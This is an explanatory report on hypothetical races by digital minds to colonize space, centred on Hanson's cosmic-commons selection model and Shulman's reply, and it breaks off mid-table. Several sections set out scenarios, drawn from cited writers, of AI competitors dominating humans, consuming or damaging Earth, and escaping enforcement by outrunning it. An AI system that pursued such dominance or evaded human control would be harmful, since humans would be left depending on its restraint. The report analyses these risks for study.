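# Races to Colonize Space and What They Would Mean for Humans on Earth

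## The question and the background it needs

Space colonization by digital minds is a hypothetical future in which intelligent computer systems, rather than people, settle the solar system and then other stars. If many such systems answer to different owners, or to nobody, they may race one another for energy and raw materials. Most humans would presumably stay on Earth, and writers disagree sharply about how the race would affect those who stay.

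One prediction is that the competitors will rush into space and leave Earth a quiet backwater. The physicist Tipler (2015) wrote in *AI's Will Save Us All* that AIs "will leave the Earth, and never look back", because they will have a universe to expand into, while humans need only a thin layer of air around one small planet. Axios (2017) reported that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber also expects AI to "march out to where the resources are" and to colonize the Milky Way within a couple of million years.

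The opposite prediction is that competitors will strip Earth because it is nearest. The online essay *On Eating the Sun* argues that uncoordinated rivals have a strong incentive to turn even the Sun into machines, because whoever has more machines has an advantage. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) argues that the size of the solar system protects nobody, just as a man with $170 billion does not give a stranger $77 merely because he could spare it.

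Both sides picture space in much the same way. Schmidhuber, in a talk that TelecomTV's *Moonshot* covered, pointed out that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light and predicted that the rest will not go unused forever. Tipler accepts that AIs might dismantle places like Mars. So even the optimists expect heavy industry in Earth's neighbourhood, and they need to explain why it would not extend to Earth.

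### Why digital minds raise the question

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) defines a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. Whether such a system feels anything matters a great deal morally, but it hardly affects who wins a race, which depends on the ability to plan, build and outbid others. In this report, a *digital competitor* is a digital mind that competes for resources, or a group, firm or state run by digital minds.

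A human pregnancy takes nine months and an education some twenty years, whereas copying a finished digital mind requires only an available computer. According to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), the supply of computers would not limit growth for long. As long as the work of digital minds pays for the hardware, manufacturers can keep making more of it, and the population can grow exponentially until some other limit stops it. If a population of a million digital minds doubled every year, it would pass eight billion, roughly today's human population, in thirteen years.

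Digital minds would also cost little to run. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If digital minds are copied until each earns only what it costs to run, wages could fall below what a human needs to survive. Humans could not then count on earning a living from work, let alone on outbidding anyone for land or sunlight.

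We can only guess how soon this could start. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists in February and March 2025, and the median estimates were a 20% chance of a first digital mind by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. If the first one is a machine-learning system and arrives by 2040, the median respondent expected digital minds to reach the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. Welfare capacity is how much well-being or suffering a population can have, so fewer than a billion digital minds could reach that level if their experience were richer than ours. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably leans towards people who already take digital minds seriously.

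Machines are far better suited to space than people are. In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Moravec (1993) observed that a sunlit vacuum is benign for mechanics and electronics but lethal to the wet chemistry of living bodies. The writer Platt, in an article excerpted by Elon University, wrote that robots need no air and tolerate weightlessness, and that the asteroid belt has plentiful minerals and no rules on pollution or safety.

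Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that a society with access to unclaimed resources in space could quickly dwarf societies without it and leave them helpless in a conflict. They think a race to grow until one side dominates may be likelier than an early attack, because coercing rivals would be much easier after achieving dominance. Humans on the weaker side would depend on the restraint of others. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a compromise that leaves humans 0.01% of all resources, but they think such a bargain would be easier to describe than to keep in force once digital minds outnumber and outpace the humans it protects.

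### Probes, swarms and a commons without owners

To build an industry at another star, a digital competitor would only have to send something that can grow one there. John von Neumann developed the first mathematical models of self-replicating machines, and later writers, including Tipler, applied the idea to interstellar probes, according to *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025), a paper on the search for alien technology. A self-replicating probe, which nobody has built yet, would reach a star system, mine local material, build up an economy there and launch more probes to do the same. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Hanson (1998) calls the probe a *seed* and the star system an *oasis*. The next section sets out that paper's model of such a race. If every seed leads to two successful ones, 37 generations yield more than 100 billion seeds, enough for a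 galaxy's worth of stars.

A civilization could also expand without leaving its own star, by building a Dyson swarm. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) describes this as a distributed shell of solar power satellites or space habitats around a star, built from dismantled asteroids, moons and planets. The collectors must orbit separately, because no single solid structure of that size, such as the sphere often pictured in popular accounts, could survive (Lacki, 2026, *Dust to Dust*). Even a design that captures only 4% of the Sun's power needs 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon, according to *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025).

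No probe or message can travel faster than light, which makes laws hard to enforce across interstellar distances. Suppose a seed breaks an agreement and leaves the solar system at 90% of light speed, and a police probe follows a year later at 99%. The police probe catches up eleven years after the seed's departure, nearly ten light-years out and well past the nearest stars. Hanson therefore assumes that nobody enforces property rights in unsettled oases and that each one goes to whoever lands first.

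Economists call a resource that is open to everyone a commons. Fish on the high seas are the usual example. If one boat leaves a fish in the water, the next boat can take it, so one crew's restraint saves nothing. The *cosmic commons* is the resources in space that nobody owns and that go to whoever arrives first. Bostrom and Shulman point out that most future resources and populations, even within the solar system, lie off Earth, so existing borders and property titles offer no stable way of dividing them. They want states to supplement the Outer Space Treaty, the 1967 agreement that bars countries from claiming territory in space.

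### The scales involved

Distances in space fall into tiers so far apart that a plan that makes sense on one tier can be absurd on the next. A light-year, the distance light travels in a year, is about 9.5 trillion kilometres. The figures for the galaxy's width and the time to cross it at a tenth of light speed are those used in *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026).

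| Journey | Distance | Time at light speed | Time at a tenth of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun to Earth | 150 million km | 8 minutes | 83 minutes |
| Sun to the nearest other star | 4.2 light-years | 4.2 years | 42 years |
| Across the galaxy | 100,000 light-years | 100,000 years | 1 million years |

The nearest star is about 270,000 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. Anyone who wants material this decade can get it only from the *home system*, meaning the Sun and everything that orbits it, but this is a tiny fraction of what is available to someone who can wait. The times in the table don't include stops. Vidal and colleagues report estimates of 50 million to a billion years for exploring the whole disk of the galaxy without approaching light speed, which is still short compared with the galaxy's age of about 13 billion years.

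Energy shows a similar spread. Ellery puts humanity's use at about 20 trillion watts. Business Today's *Kardashev's Curse* puts the Sun's output at 386 yottawatts (3.86 × 10²⁶ watts), some 19 trillion times as much. Earth intercepts only 4.5 parts in ten billion of that output, on the estimate that Yudkowsky uses, but that is still nearly 9,000 times what humanity consumes. An early competitor might well want this sunlight for reasons that a later, richer one would not have.

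### What "left alone" can mean

People who say that digital competitors would leave Earth alone may have quite different things in mind. At least five outcomes need separate names.

Earth could be *protected*, meaning that someone is able and obliged to stop trespassers even when they would gain from trespassing. Moravec imagined a version of this in which laws built into every robot company would make law-abiding companies jointly suppress outlaws, by force if necessary. The same laws could develop into a planetary defence. Anyone who wanted to outgrow human limits would have to give up the right to live on Earth.

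Or Earth could be *ignored* because taking it is not worth the trouble. In *The Limits to AIs*, Bardi compares the future border between humans and AIs to a treeline on a mountain. AIs would find much better energy sources in space and might leave most of Earth to humans. But no rule would keep them away, and just as a treeline moves when the climate changes, competitors could take Earth if doing so became worth the trouble.

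Humans might also live in peace but be *confined*. To explain why no aliens visit, some astronomers have suggested that our star system lies inside an isolated zoo, an idea Hanson mentions among the standard proposals. Life in such a zoo could go on undisturbed for ages while the keepers held everything outside it. A race to colonize space could confine humans without any keepers, if every asteroid already had an owner by the time humans built their ships.

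*Damaged* covers harm that nobody intends. For example, Peters calculated that the 4% swarm, placed at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, would warm Earth by just under 3°C. According to Business Today's account of the same work, a complete swarm near Earth's orbit would warm Earth by 140°C and boil away the oceans.

Last, Earth could be *consumed*, with its rock made into machines or its sunlight captured by someone else's collectors. The essay *But why would the AI kill us* argues that greater resources elsewhere don't rule this out, because an AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere.

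These outcomes can combine or follow one another. In Moravec's scenario, Earth is protected, and those who insist on staying human are also confined there. Competitors might ignore a planet in the first century of a race and consume it in the third.

### What humans need from outside the planet

The *homeland* of people on Earth includes the sunlight, climate and nearby space that life on the surface depends on. A competitor could ruin any of these from a distance, so a promise never to land on Earth would not be enough to keep people there alive.

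People on Earth need a steady supply of sunlight. Collectors orbiting closer to the Sun will shade Earth unless their operators keep open a gap that follows Earth around its orbit. Even small changes in sunlight matter, because a planet's temperature is roughly proportional to the fourth root of the power it absorbs. A 1% loss of sunlight cools Earth by about 0.7 kelvin, before clouds and ice amplify or dampen the change.

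Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as waste heat, which a planet can shed only by radiating it into space. Fusion-powered industry on Earth that gave off as much heat as 1% of Earth's sunlight would use nearly 90 times humanity's present power and warm the planet by the same 0.7 kelvin. Moving the machines off the planet would only partly solve the problem, because a swarm outside Earth's orbit radiates some of its heat back inward. Peters found that only a swarm extending beyond Earth's orbit could keep its solar cells cool enough to work well while letting life on Earth persist, and even then Earth would need some system of temperature control.

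Debris is the least obvious danger. The parts of a swarm cross paths at speeds comparable to their orbital speed, about 30 kilometres per second at Earth's distance from the Sun. One collision throws out fragments that shatter other parts, and the cascade grinds everything down to dust. Lacki estimates that a full swarm on random orbits would destroy itself almost at once. Careful arrangement and constant steering prevent this, but if the steering stopped, Jupiter's pull would wreck a swarm at Earth's distance within a few hundred thousand years, according to Lacki's earlier paper *Ground to Dust* (2025).

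Sunlight pushes the finest grains out of the solar system, and if the swarm were closer to the Sun than Earth is, many of them would cross Earth's orbit on the way. Lacki studies whether astronomers could detect dead alien swarms, not how much of this material would hit a nearby planet, so the size of the danger remains an open question. But if a swarm's owners abandoned it to join a race to the stars, Earth would need somebody to stay behind and maintain it or take it down.

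## Why an unregulated race favours the fastest colonists

Whether anyone would abandon a working Dyson swarm for distant stars depends on what future minds will want, which nobody can find out yet. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson tried to predict how colonists would behave without first deciding what they value. Suppose colonists leave home with different goals, and some of those goals make them travel faster. After enough generations, nearly all the colonists on the outer boundary of settled space, the *leading edge*, will descend from fast travellers, because everyone else will be behind them. Hanson calls this a selection effect, and it is strongest at the leading edge.

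Hanson wrote the paper for people who search for alien civilizations, a field in which most of the social theory came from astronomers' hunches. Carl Sagan and William Newman had reasoned that aggressive societies wipe themselves out once they have terrible weapons, leaving the galaxy to peaceful societies that hardly grow. Others, including Tipler, expected life to spread into every niche. Both camps began with a view of what advanced societies are like, but Hanson's argument needs only a few colonists who differ from the rest. A civilization whose members are mostly content to stay home can still colonize the galaxy if it lets a few restless ones leave. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998), an essay on why we see no aliens, gives the example of imperial China, which closed itself to exploration for a time while competing peoples filled the gap.

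### What the model assumes

The model's first assumption is that no one can enforce property rights in unsettled oases. When Hanson circulated the paper on a mailing list in March 1998, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that nearby colonists might do the policing that a distant home government could not, or might shun and attack the descendants of anyone who had jumped the queue. Hanson (1998), in a reply headed *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubted that either would work. The wave of colonists already moves at the fastest speed anyone can sustain, so the resources needed to catch a cheat rise roughly exponentially with the cheat's lead. Shunning would have to cover every probe that could not prove its ancestry, and cheats who stayed ahead of everyone else might not care.

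Dai also suggested that a large region whose colonists shared one ancestry could keep order inside and race only at its borders. Hanson answered that such a region would still fear falling behind its neighbours. In a second reply, Hanson (1998) added that the interiors probably wouldn't stay untouched for long, but that someone would have to work out a model to find out. This is a gap in the theory. Hanson had told Dai that he liked assuming no property rights at all because selection alone then determines how colonists behave. With partial rights, their behaviour would depend on their values, which he did not know how to predict.

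The claim that the first to land stays in possession depends on how hard it is to conquer a settled oasis. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), a book chapter that retells the model in plain words, assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need. Weapons fired from a distance might wreck an oasis, but they would not capture its resources. If conquest were easy, the race would favour good fighters over fast travellers, and much of the argument that follows would fail.

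Selection also requires that colonists differ in how they colonize, that each colony be free to act on its own preferences, and that descendants mostly take after their ancestors. Digital minds can copy themselves exactly, which keeps their goals stable but produces little new variety, so most of the variety might have to come from the competitors who start the race. Hanson thinks one or two groups determined to win, whatever they had to sacrifice, would suffice, given enough generations of competition.

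Colonization takes many generations in Hanson's model because seeds travel in short hops. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably fly a million light-years in one go, and that the fastest way to cover a very long distance is to stop often and build new seeds. According to *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018), a study of how fast a civilization could settle the universe, evolutionary pressure could have so much influence in Hanson's model because the hops are short. If a civilization needed only a few enormous hops, selection would have far fewer generations to act on.

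The last assumption is that everyone has the same technology and that it no longer improves. Hanson considers this plausible once physicists know the laws of nature well and engineers have explored a very wide range of designs. While engines are still improving, a late starter can overtake an early one. Sandberg calculates that on a journey of a billion light-years at close to light speed, going faster by one part in a billion makes up for leaving a year later. The leaders may then be whoever timed their departure well, and we can infer little about their character from their position.

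Hanson claims at least a 5% chance that his whole analysis will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. Much depends on what happens before the race starts. If a strong and stable government gave every colonist nearly the same personality for a million years, colonization would proceed at whatever pace that personality favoured, even a slow one. Such a government has a limited period in which to act. While the economy around the home star is growing or innovating quickly, richer and better-equipped expeditions can overrun anyone who leaves without permission. Once growth at home slows, those who leave become increasingly hard to catch.

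*Against the Empire* (2008) argues that we should not expect interstellar expansion by default. It says that expansion will always take substantial resources under known physics, and that the claim that life fills every available niche does not carry over to civilizations. The essay treats Hanson's scenario as almost a reductio ad absurdum of expansionism, and holds that because we can see the danger so early, we must avoid it. This is a good reason to want to prevent the race, but it doesn't show that anyone could.

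Hanson (2000), in a message headed *Re: predictions if wave passed here*, replied to people who expected intelligent or compassionate beings to find something better to do. He compared the colonists to firms that would all profit from keeping prices high. Each firm also profits from secretly undercutting the others, so prices usually fall far below what the firms would like, however clever their managers are. Colonists would need to be able to coordinate and bind themselves. A single colonizing agency might assign rights to the stars and take its time, but it could do little about others who slipped out ahead of it. Hanson thought that stopping them would require a way to project force farther and faster than reproducing colonists can travel, and he found such a technology hard to imagine.

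### The growth equation

Hanson treats settlement as a repeating cycle that runs from one landing to the next. The equation at the heart of the paper gives the number of seeds that one successful landing delivers to the next stopping place:

G = R(T − x/v) / (C × A)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | Number of new seeds that one landed seed can expect to deliver alive to the next stopping place |
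| x | Distance that each new seed flies |
| v | Speed of a seed in flight |
| T | Time from one landing to the next, including both growth and flight |
| T − x/v | Time that the colony spends at the oasis before launching |
| R | Resources that the colony has for making seeds after that time, once it has paid for its launch facilities |
| C | Cost of one more seed, which depends on the seed's speed and hardness |
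| A | Number of seeds that the colony must launch for one to survive the flight |

R is a function of the time in the brackets after it, not multiplied by it. A flight over distance x at speed v takes x/v years, which leaves the rest of the cycle for growth. Dividing the colony's resources by the amount needed to make one seed gives the number of seeds the colony can launch, and dividing that number by A gives the number that arrive. *Hardness* is a seed's ability to survive dust, radiation and its own breakdowns.

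A colony can therefore raise G by staying longer, which gives it more resources, or by aiming for a nearer target, which loses fewer seeds. Losses rise quickly with distance because, according to Sandberg's study, a probe's chance of avoiding dangerous dust grains falls exponentially with the distance it travels. So the number of probes a colony must launch to get one through rises exponentially with distance.

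In general a seed may also find its target already occupied, and Hanson multiplies G by the probability of finding a free one. At the leading edge nearly every oasis is free, so this factor is close to one. The colonists who stay there are those who solve the following problem:

maximise x/T, subject to G = 1

The quantity x/T is the distance gained per cycle divided by the length of the cycle, which is the average speed at which a line of descendants moves outward. G = 1 means that, on average, only one of the seeds launched from an oasis survives to settle a new oasis.

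Suppose a lineage at the front placed two colonies for every one it had before. Some of its members could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther, losing the spare seed in each generation but gaining speed. They would pull ahead and become the new leading edge, and their descendants could make the same trade until they had no seeds to spare. A lineage with G below one would die out. The front therefore settles at exactly one surviving seed per colony, and the colonists who fill in the galaxy are mostly those who have dropped behind the front.

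The 2008 chapter points out that plants are in a similar position. A plant may scatter thousands of seeds, but on average only one grows into a plant that scatters seeds of its own. When Hanson first announced the paper, he wrote that "great growth at oases is matched by great death between them". For colonists, the average is exactly one when the front is flat. When the front is curved, the volume ahead is larger than the volume behind, and the leaders slow down slightly so that more of their seeds survive to populate it.

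### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A seed lands and needs 100 years to set up a working economy. The colony then has one unit of resources, which doubles every year until it reaches the oasis's limit of 2⁴⁰ units, about 1.1 trillion. Each new seed takes one unit to build and flies at half the speed of light. A fraction 1/e (about 37%) of the seeds survives every 10 light-years of travel. When the colony leaves, it turns all its resources into seeds and sends them to the distance at which the expected number of survivors is one.

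If the colony launches its seeds in year 120, it has doubled twenty times and can send about a million. After 139 light-years, one in a million still works. The flight takes 277 years, so the time from landing to landing is 397 years and the average speed is 0.35c, where c is the speed of light. The table repeats this calculation for other departure dates.

| Year of departure | Seeds launched | Length of the hop | Landing to landing | Speed of the wave |
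|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1,024 | 69 light-years | 249 years | 0.28c |
| 120 | 1.05 million | 139 light-years | 397 years | 0.35c |
| 130 | 1.07 billion | 208 light-years | 546 years | 0.38c |
| 140 | 1.1 trillion | 277 light-years | 695 years | 0.40c |
| 200 | 1.1 trillion | 277 light-years | 755 years | 0.37c |
| 300 | 1.1 trillion | 277 light-years | 855 years | 0.32c |

The fastest strategy is to use the oasis until year 140, just as growth ends, and then leave. Before then, each extra year doubles the number of seeds, which lengthens the hop by 6.9 light-years but adds one year of waiting and nearly fourteen years of flight. The added distance is therefore covered at 0.47c, which is faster than the wave's average and so raises it. After year 140, waiting adds no range and only slows the wave.

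Small differences in speed add up over the roughly 361 hops of 277 light-years it takes to cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide. A lineage that leaves every stop in year 200 reaches the far side about 21,600 years after one that leaves in year 140. If a lineage leaves in year 140 but flies only 270 light-years per hop, two seeds survive instead of one, and its numbers double every generation. It loses only half a percent of its speed, but it still crosses the galaxy about 1,300 years late. Faster lineages therefore take the oases ahead of it, however numerous it becomes.

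The example also shows why colonists would pay so much for tougher seeds. If engineers could halve the danger, so that 1/e of the seeds survived every 20 light-years, a colony would need only a million seeds, rather than a trillion, to get one across 277 light-years. It would then be willing to pay up to a million times as much for each. If the tougher seeds cost only a thousand times as much, a colony could launch about a billion, each hop would grow to 416 light-years, and the wave would speed up to 0.43c. Hanson derives this trade-off in general for seeds that face a constant risk per light-year: a trillion plain seeds are worth a million that penetrate twice as far, which are worth a thousand that penetrate twice as far again.

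Real waves might move much faster than those in the table. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) consider alien civilizations that expand steadily and visibly change the regions they occupy. If such civilizations expanded slowly, some of their regions should look large in our sky, but astronomers see none. Hanson and colleagues infer that any such aliens expand very fast, perhaps at more than three-quarters of light speed. This is evidence about achievable speeds only if such aliens exist.

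### When the fastest colonists leave

Growth in the example stops abruptly, so the right time to leave is obvious. In an economy that uses up its best materials first, growth would slow gradually. Hanson shows that in this case, if seeds face a constant risk per light-year, colonists at the leading edge do not launch until the growth of their resources has begun to slow (Result 2 in the paper).

In the equations, if the risk is constant, the range of a hop is proportional to the number of doublings the colony has completed. Speed is therefore highest if the colony leaves when its average number of doublings per year since landing, including the unproductive years of set-up, reaches its peak. The colony should stay as long as its current growth is above its average to date, and leave when the two are equal. By year 140 in the example, the average is about 22% a year, so the colony should stay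 if it could still grow by 30% a year from poorer materials, but leave if it could manage only 15%.

A more general version covers colonists who have fallen behind as well as those in front. Hanson assumes that the whole wave moves outward without changing shape. Everywhere in such a wave, colonists launch seeds only when growth at the oasis is slowing, and seeds land only when the risk of staying in flight is rising (Result 9). If growth were steady or speeding up, another year of it would be worth at least as much as the last, so a colony that had found the last year worthwhile would have no reason to leave yet. Likewise, there is no reason for a seed to land while each further light-year is no more dangerous than the one before.

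The rising risk matters because, if the danger per light-year were exactly constant, seeds in crowded regions would always do better to fly on towards emptier ones than to land among rivals. No seed would ever land, which Hanson recognises as nonsense. The worked example can assume a constant risk only because there is no crowding at the very front.

Hanson finds that, under fairly mild conditions, a colony sends out almost all its seeds together, in a single exodus, rather than sending a few early as insurance. A colony can put its output into its own growth or into seeds, and each year of delay makes a seed less valuable because other colonists are taking the good oases. While the colony grows faster than seeds lose value, reinvesting a unit of output yields more than enough extra seeds later to make up for the delay. Once growth falls below that rate, the colony does better to send its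 seeds immediately.

Sandberg reaches a similar conclusion from the physics of fast probes. In one of his examples, two groups race to a destination 200 light-years away. The richer group commits 80% of a solar system's resources and leaves at once at 0.83c, arriving after 240 years. The poorer group can reach only 0.55c and would need 361 years. But if it first settles nearby systems, gathers their resources and then heads for the target, it can arrive in 214 years. It must spend at least seven years gathering resources to have any chance of winning, and no more than forty, or the richer group's head start becomes too large.

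As Sandberg says, this works only because the richer group made the mistake of not gathering nearby resources too. If both sides play well, the better-resourced side wins, and the weaker one may do best to launch early and in secret. That complicates applying Hanson's rule to the beginning of a race. His timing results describe colonists after many generations of selection, and they apply to the first departures from a home star only to the extent that the founders already behave like the eventual winners. The founders might do so if they cared about having descendants at the front. They would then keep building at home, which for humans means the solar system, until growth there slowed.

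### What burns

The word "burning" is slightly misleading. In March 1999 David Blenkinsop, a member of the same mailing list, asked what colonists could use up. Phosphorus, for example, is essential to life as we know it, but settlers would have no reason to destroy its atoms. Hanson (1999), in *Burning Cosmic Commons*, answered that colonists use up whatever lets a seed grow quickly into a site that can launch more seeds. If seeds grew faster in comets than in asteroids, a wave of colonization might leave behind plenty of asteroids and very few comets. The 2008 chapter adds the assumption that nobody can quickly reuse these resources for another purpose.

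Burning the cosmic commons therefore means using resources for speed that could have supported lives. The engines expel the fuel, and the metal ends up in seeds that break apart between the stars. In the worked example, each colony turns a trillion units of wealth into seeds to produce one new colony. If one unit could keep one digital mind running, each stop would use up resources that could have sustained a trillion minds.

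Most of the resources used this way bring very little benefit to the colonists as a group. If they could all agree to launch in year 120 with a million seeds each, the wave would move at 0.35c and cross the galaxy in about 287,000 years, compared with 250,000 for the racers. A colony that kept back a single unit in year 120 would have its trillion units again by year 160, and its inhabitants could live on them for as long as they lasted. Racing gets the colonists across the galaxy 13% sooner but uses a million times as many resources at each stop, and if all of them speed up equally, none gains a larger share of the stars.

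No colony can get this benefit by holding back alone, because its seeds would arrive to find the oases taken. Racers could also leave a unit behind, but Hanson expects stragglers who share the racers' values to use whatever they have to catch up.

The waste in this example is enormous because of the numbers chosen. Hanson's equations show which way selection pushes, but he does not estimate what fraction of a galaxy's resources colonists would burn. Sandberg, using different assumptions about probes, doubts that the fraction would be large.

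### Life at the leading edge

The 2008 chapter describes life for colonists at the front as "hardscrapple", meaning tough and without luxuries, after a dish made from what is left of a pig once the good parts are gone. Their lives would be as hard as those of most wild animals today and most humans through history. A long competition would have removed anyone inclined to build the mansions, giant computers that calculate further digits of pi, or gas clouds sculpted into works of art that people tend to imagine in a future with vast resources and perfect technology. Hanson allows that some settled descendants may do such things.

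The seeds could range in size from a grain of pollen to a battleship, and may carry one mind or the instructions for building trillions. Colonists put almost no resources into comforts when they could use them to grow or travel faster. They neglect the state they leave an oasis in, because they will be gone before it matters, and the damage their seeds do to the space they pass through.

Colonists at the front also come to choose similar oases, stay for similar lengths of time and launch similar numbers of similar seeds, because anyone who did things very differently has already fallen behind. Differences too small for us to notice might matter a great deal to them. Hanson imagines groups that build their identities around such details and argue over whether the leaders got ahead through skill or luck. Colonists could easily judge rank by distance from the front, since those nearest it are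 more likely to have the better strategy and will have more influence over what comes next.

Selection would also shape colonists' attitude to danger. A colonist who launches a trillion seeds can accept losing nearly all of them, because accidents to separate seeds average out across a wide front. But if every seed in one part of the front misjudges the same cloud of dust, an entire lineage may disappear, so colonists would probably be warier of risks that hit a whole region at once.

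Even the front would not move at a constant speed. Stars are much scarcer outside a galaxy, but the hazards of flight probably don't decline by as much. Colonists near the galaxy's rim would therefore stay longer at each oasis to build up reserves before crossing into emptier space with slower seeds that survive longer. They would value small satellite galaxies as places to restock. Selection favours slower colonists where going slower gets their lineage farther in the end.

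Hanson allows that the colonists might find value, nobility and happiness in a tough existence that seems normal to them, and his model doesn't predict their music, their languages or the structure of their minds. But in the model, a lineage that spends time on anything other than the race falls behind. In the worked example, a lineage that gave up one year at every stop, whether to make art or to fence off a nature reserve, would reach the far side of the galaxy 361 years late. By then its rivals would have landed there, used up what they wanted and left.

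## How much a competitor could afford besides speed

A lineage that gives up a year at every stop drops out of the race, but some commitments would delay it by far less than a year. In 2012 Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argued that colonists could keep almost any goal they liked with only a negligible loss.

Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start colonizing an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and they produce little welfare, or even misery. If the Locusts were certain to win nearly everything, nobody could do much to prevent the waste. But if the two sides were evenly matched and split the universe without burning up its resources, the result could be half as good as a Eudaimonian monopoly.

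Shulman thought the Eudaimonians and the Locusts would be almost exactly matched, because the Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' strategy. They race as hard as they can until they reach the most distant galaxies, and only then use any resources for happy lives. The plan depends on four premises.

### A trillionth slower

The first premise is that instructions weigh almost nothing. A probe that has to build an economy at another star needs an AI, star maps and a large technical library, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman guessed that an order to turn to welfare after the race would add about one part in a billion to that data. The data may be a tiny part of a probe that also carries engines, fuel, shielding and a factory, so Shulman suggested that the order might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. In the time the Locusts travel 10 billion light-years,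 the Eudaimonians would travel 9,999,999,999.99 and so arrive less than four days late. Chance differences in the spacing of stars or in collisions with debris would matter far more.

A more detailed design gives a similar answer. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, allow 30 grams for the part of a probe that lands and reproduces, including a few grams of data. If data make up a tenth of the payload, Shulman's extra instructions add one part in ten billion to the mass, a hundred times his figure of one trillionth. But extra mass barely slows a probe travelling near the speed of light. At 99% of light speed, a probe that is 1% heavier flies about 0.017% slower on the same launch energy. The Eudaimonians would lose 1.7 parts in a trillion of their speed and arrive about six days late.

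One commenter on Shulman's argument doubted that anyone could write "maximize welfare" as a compact instruction. Shulman answered that choosing a goal and storing it are separate problems. The probe could also carry a simple order to obey later messages from home. This would give the founders more time to think, but anyone able to forge such a message could take over the colony.

The premise of a finite universe matters because in an endless one, any speed penalty would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians. Over a trillion trillion light-years, travelling a trillionth slower would leave the Eudaimonians a trillion light-years behind. Our universe is expanding, and distant galaxies recede too fast for anyone to reach. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a probe leaving now at 99% of light speed could reach galaxies currently up to about 13 billion light-years away. At half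 the speed of light, the limit is about 4 billion.

If colonists travel in short hops, like the 277-light-year hops of the earlier worked example, covering 13 billion light-years would take about 48 million stops. Even a one-day delay at each stop would add up to some 130,000 years. Shulman's argument therefore works for goals that colonists can carry as data and put off until later, but not for goals that need attention at every stop.

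### Faithful copies and postponed rewards

The Eudaimonians could guard against being changed by copying errors before they arrived. Living things mutate because they copy their genes imperfectly, but computers can compare several copies of a file and correct the differences. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given place, a majority vote will be wrong there about three times in a trillion. The spare copies would also weigh little, since one gram holds more than 100 exabytes at the storage density of DNA, which Armstrong and Sandberg use as a realistic benchmark.

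A commenter objected that a mutant lineage that stopped caring about happiness might still outcompete the others and take over. Accurate copying makes such mutants rarer but not less competitive. A mutant that saves a trillionth of its travel time by dropping the goal has hardly any advantage, but one that saves a year at every stop could overrun the front. Error correction also protects only the stored instructions, so a mind that learns and redesigns itself could reinterpret its goals even if every bit is copied correctly.

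The remaining premise is that colonists can delay spending on welfare. Shulman accepts that the Eudaimonians would burn resources at first, because a little extra speed early on can win many later colonies. Locusts stuck behind the front might dismantle whole solar systems to build rockets with a one-in-ten-trillion chance of catching up. As the universe fills, fewer colonies are left to win, and colonists at the last oases have no reason to burn anything. Those last oases also hold most of the wealth. Seven-eighths of a sphere's volume lies beyond half its radius, so colonists who spare only the resources beyond that distance still keep most of the reachable universe.

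Hanson replied in the comments that this could work, and that a group with a large share of the initial frontier could end up with a large share of the unburned resources. The group would first have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use its oases only after those oases had fallen too far behind to affect the race. Hanson said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman thought it would be easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human with that much patience.

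The two disagree less than the Locusts might suggest. Hanson had already written in his 2008 chapter that competition selects "only weakly" against leaving a few colonists behind to settle down. His model predicts that the front will be full of racers, but it does not rule out others enjoying what the racers leave.

### Keeping what the race has won

Postponing the reward is pointless if somebody else can take it in the meantime. Another objection in the comments was that if defending an oasis takes a lot of resources, its owners will have to devote all of them to weapons, leaving none for happiness.

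The need to brake favours the defender, who can build weapons from local rock. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) points out that an invasion ship must carry its own braking fuel, because it cannot expect help at its destination, and that its owners must spend energy accelerating this fuel too. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fusion rocket that brings 30 grams to rest from 80% of light speed weighs 13.6 tonnes at launch, or about 450 tonnes for every kilogram that arrives.

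Sandberg adds that defenders could destroy their resources rather than surrender them, so an invader who only wants resources would lose by attacking. This is a good threat if an oasis contains only fuel and metal, but a poor one for an inhabited planet, because carrying it out would kill the people it was meant to protect.

The same commenter asked why anyone would pay for probes that make strangers happy billions of years later, when plain replicators would be easier to build. Shulman replied that the first launches would require mobilizing huge resources and that few people would rally behind Locusts. Backers of probes with a purpose could at least hope for defence, scientific information and perhaps some materials from nearby stars. This reply depends on launches being expensive, which they may not be.

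### A race with only two steps

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show how easily a civilization could spread between galaxies, because easy travel makes the absence of visible aliens more puzzling. They assume that engineers will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature and to automate any task. In their design, a Dyson swarm built from the planet Mercury powers fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, so the probes need fuel only for braking. Probes would meet little matter between galaxies, and a longer trip would mostly just take more time. The civilization could therefore send probes directly to every reachable galaxy.

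| | Fission brakes | Fusion brakes | Antimatter brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed | 0.5c | 0.8c | 0.99c |
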